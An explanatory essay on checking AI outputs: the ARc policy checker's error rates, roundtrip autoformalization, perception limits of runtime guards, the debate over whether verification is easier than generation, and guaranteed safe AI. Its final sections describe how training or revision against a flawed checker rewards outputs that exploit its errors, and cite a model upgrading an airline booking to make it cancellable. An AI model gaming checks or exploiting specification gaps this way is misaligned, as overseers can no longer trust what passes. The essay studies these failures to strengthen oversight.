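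In one example, a pensioner with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says she can't. With the ordinary senior discount, admission costs $35.75 including tax. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission, and if she used $15 of credit, she would pay $35.34, even though using credit reduces her discount. Two Claude models judged the chatbot's answer correct. The solver found the cheaper way to pay, so ARc did not approve the answer.

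An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness" for ARc, but they define it as the share of all decisions that are not false acceptances. A checker that rejected everything would score 100%. ARc is not sound in the sense used for plan validators, because it accepted some wrong answers. The table covers 558 decisions on wrong answers and 1,131 on correct ones.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong |
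|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, one translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 7.8% |
| ARc, three translations that agree | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 5.6% |
| Three language models as judges, unanimous | 30 | 366 (32.4%) | 7.6% |
| LINC, an earlier system that uses logic | 1 | 75 (6.6%) | 1.3% |

With one translation, ARc accepted 4.8% of wrong answers. If three translations made mistakes independently, all three would accept the same wrong answer about once in 9,000 cases. The actual rate was 1.8%, or about once in 56. The translations share a set of policy rules, which nobody had corrected in this test, and language models tend to misread the same sentences. The researchers made the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a condition, so the rates may differ for a chatbot's natural mistakes.

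Correcting the rules by hand helped in a small test on an airline's refund policy. ARc then accepted none of the 18 wrong answers, down from two, and 20 of the 44 correct answers, up from 11. The corrections took several hours, and about two thirds of the test cases were available during that work. Some of the problems lay in the policy itself, which offers refunds for delays of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify. The airline has to decide that, because no translator can settle it.

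Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a test that needs no reference answer. A language model translates a rule into logic, back into ordinary language, and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. A mismatch shows that there is a mistake somewhere, but a match is weaker evidence that the translations are right. For example, if the first translation turns "open B only if A is stuck" into "if A is stuck, open B", and the later steps preserve that wrong meaning, the two versions will match. A person could still notice the change by comparing the retranslated sentence with the original.

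Comparing a solver's results on examples can miss errors too. *LeanGuard* (2026) mentions research on wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. Human reviewers can also miss errors. *Soteria*'s developers had to correct rules they had already reviewed.

### A guard depends on its picture of the world

Complete and correct rules don't help if the checker applies them to an inaccurate model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide an autonomous system into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which uses the model to decide what to do. Engineers can guard the actions with thoroughly verified conventional software, as in runtime assurance, but the guard has to check those actions against the model. A self-driving car builds its model with machine learning, and nobody knows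 how to give strong assurance that such a model is accurate. If the model omits a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits her.

Their example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in March 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfect collision check could have missed the danger if it relied on that software's output.

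Bloomfield and Rushby's main remedy is a guard that doesn't need machine learning for perception. A drone that is safe anywhere inside a fixed area needs only a conventional navigation system to check its position. A shuttle bus could run on its own track instead of sharing the road. For cars on ordinary roads, the closest equivalent is automatic emergency braking with a simple sensor such as radar. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider strong assurance feasible for a narrow task such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But this guard ignores other hazards, and its sudden braking can be unnecessary or cause a rear-end collision.

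An additional safety layer could make emergency interventions rarer. Suppose the car's main system sees an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box, and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an obstruction at the last moment and stop the car hard. An intermediate safety system, with its own simpler model, could treat the object as a possible hazard earlier and change lanes. Nuclear plants use a similar layer that tries to correct problems before an emergency shutdown is needed.

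The extra layer helps less if it relies on the main system's model of the world. Separate perception software could detect things the main system misses, but then the car needs a way to choose between the two models when they conflict. It is also hard to know how much protection the second system adds, because that depends, as with two plan checkers, on whether the two systems fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby see no strong reason to assume independence, because some situations are difficult for every system, and no feasible amount of testing could confirm it. For example, training data for either system would be unlikely to include an accident like the one in San Francisco in which a car driven by a human threw a pedestrian under a self-driving car.

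They also suggest using different simple guards in different conditions, such as radar and braking in city traffic, and cameras and speed control on highways. The vehicle must then recognise the conditions correctly, though this is easier than recognising everything on the road. Another option is for the perception system to predict the next sensor readings and investigate any that differ. This can miss consistent errors. If the system never detects white trucks against clouds, it will predict an empty road, and its sensors will seem to confirm the prediction.

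Even with all these remedies, most of the assurance still comes from the simple guard. The other layers reduce how often it has to act, but they don't provide a strong guarantee against hazards it can't detect.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The complexity results for plans cover problems with an exact definition of a correct answer. A broader dispute is over whether people can check work they could not produce themselves, including research and engineering by AI systems. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on making AI systems follow human intentions, argued that evaluation is easier than generation for a wide range of tasks. He noted that most computer scientists believe P differs from NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. He also argued that it is easier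 to see who is winning a game than to play well, to compare two smartphones than to build a better one, and to review a scientific paper than to write it.

An NP problem comes with a complete specification, but nobody has written down everything that makes a smartphone or a paper good. Leike's argument therefore depends on evaluators recognising the qualities that matter when they compare smartphones or review papers.

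John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that the first example is circular. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that solutions are usually easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops, so checking is harder than writing even though the specification is complete.

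The counterexample has limited force if users can choose which programs to accept. They could reject any program without a proof that it stops, or accept only programs with a fixed limit on the number of steps. As with a certificate, the generator supplies more evidence and the checker gives up some completeness. This works only if useful programs can meet the stricter requirement.

Wentworth's argument about buyers doesn't depend on computability. In another essay from 2022, he discussed single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow indoor air outside and so draw warm air into the building through gaps elsewhere. Buyers feel the cold air from the machine and give it good reviews, because they don't know to look for the warm air. Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, argued that Wentworth had overestimated the loss of efficiency. Even if the loss is small, the example shows how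 a buyer can be satisfied with a product without knowing about a flaw in it.

One reply is that flaws are often easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. A tester can measure the warm air, publish the result and add it to everyone's list of requirements. Language models can do some of this work by criticising each other's outputs. However, someone has to find the flaw first, and a critic's failure to find one does not show that there are none. Buyers who hire an expert also have to judge whether the expert is competent.

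Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gave a more specific account. He listed five properties that make a task easy to verify:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

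Wei also described work that is harder to check than to produce, such as an essay full of false claims that each take time to refute. Preparing an answer key for a puzzle or good tests for a programming task can make solutions easy to check.

Wei's conditions come close to requiring a complete specification. The valve validator meets the second and third. Whether it meets the fourth depends on the missing overheating rule, which running the validator faster or more often won't supply. Wei's account therefore fits much of the evidence on both sides. Leike's examples are persuasive where people agree on quality and can see it, while Wentworth's buyers lack a check that measures what they care about.

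### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

If the specification is the hard part, one response is to put much more work into writing it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a probability. For the fuel system, the proof might show that the chance of overheating the engine is below one in a million per burn.

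Dalrymple and colleagues' approach extends the methods used for plans to systems with much wider effects. They acknowledge that the proof holds only relative to the world model, and they discuss several levels of rigour for each part. The specification must also cover every harm that matters. Engineers can list forbidden valve positions, but nobody has a comparable list for an AI system that gives medical advice to millions of people.

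Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on the world model. Proofs are about symbols, and checking whether those symbols describe the world requires measurement. Many of the most serious dangers involve biology or human behaviour, which nobody can model in enough detail. For example, proving that a DNA-making machine will never produce anything harmful would require a model of what each sequence does in a human body. Even with a good model, people would need accurate data on the current state and regular inspections to confirm that the hardware still matches the proof. These objections would apply even if the specification were complete.

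Engineers can sometimes avoid modelling the whole world by choosing a stricter rule that is easier to check. If they can prove that a drone stays inside an empty area, they don't have to predict everything it might hit. A DNA-making machine could accept only sequences from an approved list, but people would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and researchers could no longer order new sequences freely. Dickson's objections therefore apply more to broad guarantees about AI than to guarantees for a well-understood device. For the fuel system, they amount to the familiar advice to test the valves and sensors as well as the plan.

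### Why optimisation finds a checker's errors

A checker with a low error rate on ordinary outputs can fail much more often when training or repeated revision favours outputs that pass it. This can happen with no deliberate attempt to exploit the checker's errors.

Suppose a generator can't yet solve a certain task, and one in 10,000 of its outputs is wrong but passes the check. Training that makes accepted outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely would reward only these wrong outputs, because the generator never produces a correct one. With enough training, it may produce almost nothing else. If one in 100 outputs were correct, most of the reward would go to correct outputs instead. As with retries, a checker's errors matter most on the tasks the generator is least likely to solve.

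The same effect occurs when a checker gives scores:

score = true quality + the checker's error.

Choosing the output with the highest score selects for both quality and checker error. If the two are independent and follow the same bell curve, the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs will on average be 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and the checker will overrate it by the same amount, though it does not overrate a typical output. Selection still improves quality in this case, but if large errors are more common than exceptional quality, searching through more outputs mostly finds errors.

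Optimisation tends to produce unusual outputs, which are often cases that nobody has tested. For instance, a simulator might wrongly predict extra thrust when a valve opens and closes 50 times a second. Engineers would hardly ever propose such a plan, so years of ordinary use might not reveal the bug, but a program searching for the plan with the most thrust would find it quickly. Bloomfield and Rushby raise a related concern about designs so original that the checking tool can't handle them, such as an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ.

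An and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They had a language model revise rejected answers up to ten times, using each checker's feedback. One checker, a language model that judges each part of an answer separately, accepted 38.7% of the answers at first and all of them after the revisions. A stricter panel of three language models accepted 23.8% of the original answers and 54.2% of the revised ones. So the revisions probably improved many answers, but the first checker's acceptance rate rose about twice as much as the panel's.

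The same experiment included 14 questions that can't be answered from the source texts. After the revisions, three of the checkers accepted an answer to each of these questions, while the panel accepted answers to nine and ARc to one. The researchers count all of these as false acceptances, although a revised answer that only said the information wasn't in the text might have been right. The drawback of ARc's strictness is that it accepted only 23.6% of all the revised answers.

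Training against a checker could have a stronger effect than ten revisions. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trains a translator of formal rules with a verifier's results as the reward, and proposes using verification again to filter the translator's outputs. The training can teach the translator to avoid real mistakes. But if the verifier has an error, training may favour outputs that exploit it, and a filter with the same error will let them through.

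It is therefore safer to have a second check that is not used in training or revision, and to have people examine a sample of the accepted outputs. The second check should differ from the first in more than its wording, for example by measuring thrust on real hardware instead of running another simulation. Training the generator on the second check's results can teach it to exploit that check's errors too.

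A generator can't exploit errors in a sound checker, but a capable one can still find gaps in the specification, as GPT-5.4-mini did when it upgraded an airline reservation to make it eligible for cancellation. A program that searched for maximum thrust would be just as likely to choose the plan "open A, open B, fire", which would pass every check until someone added the rule about overheating.
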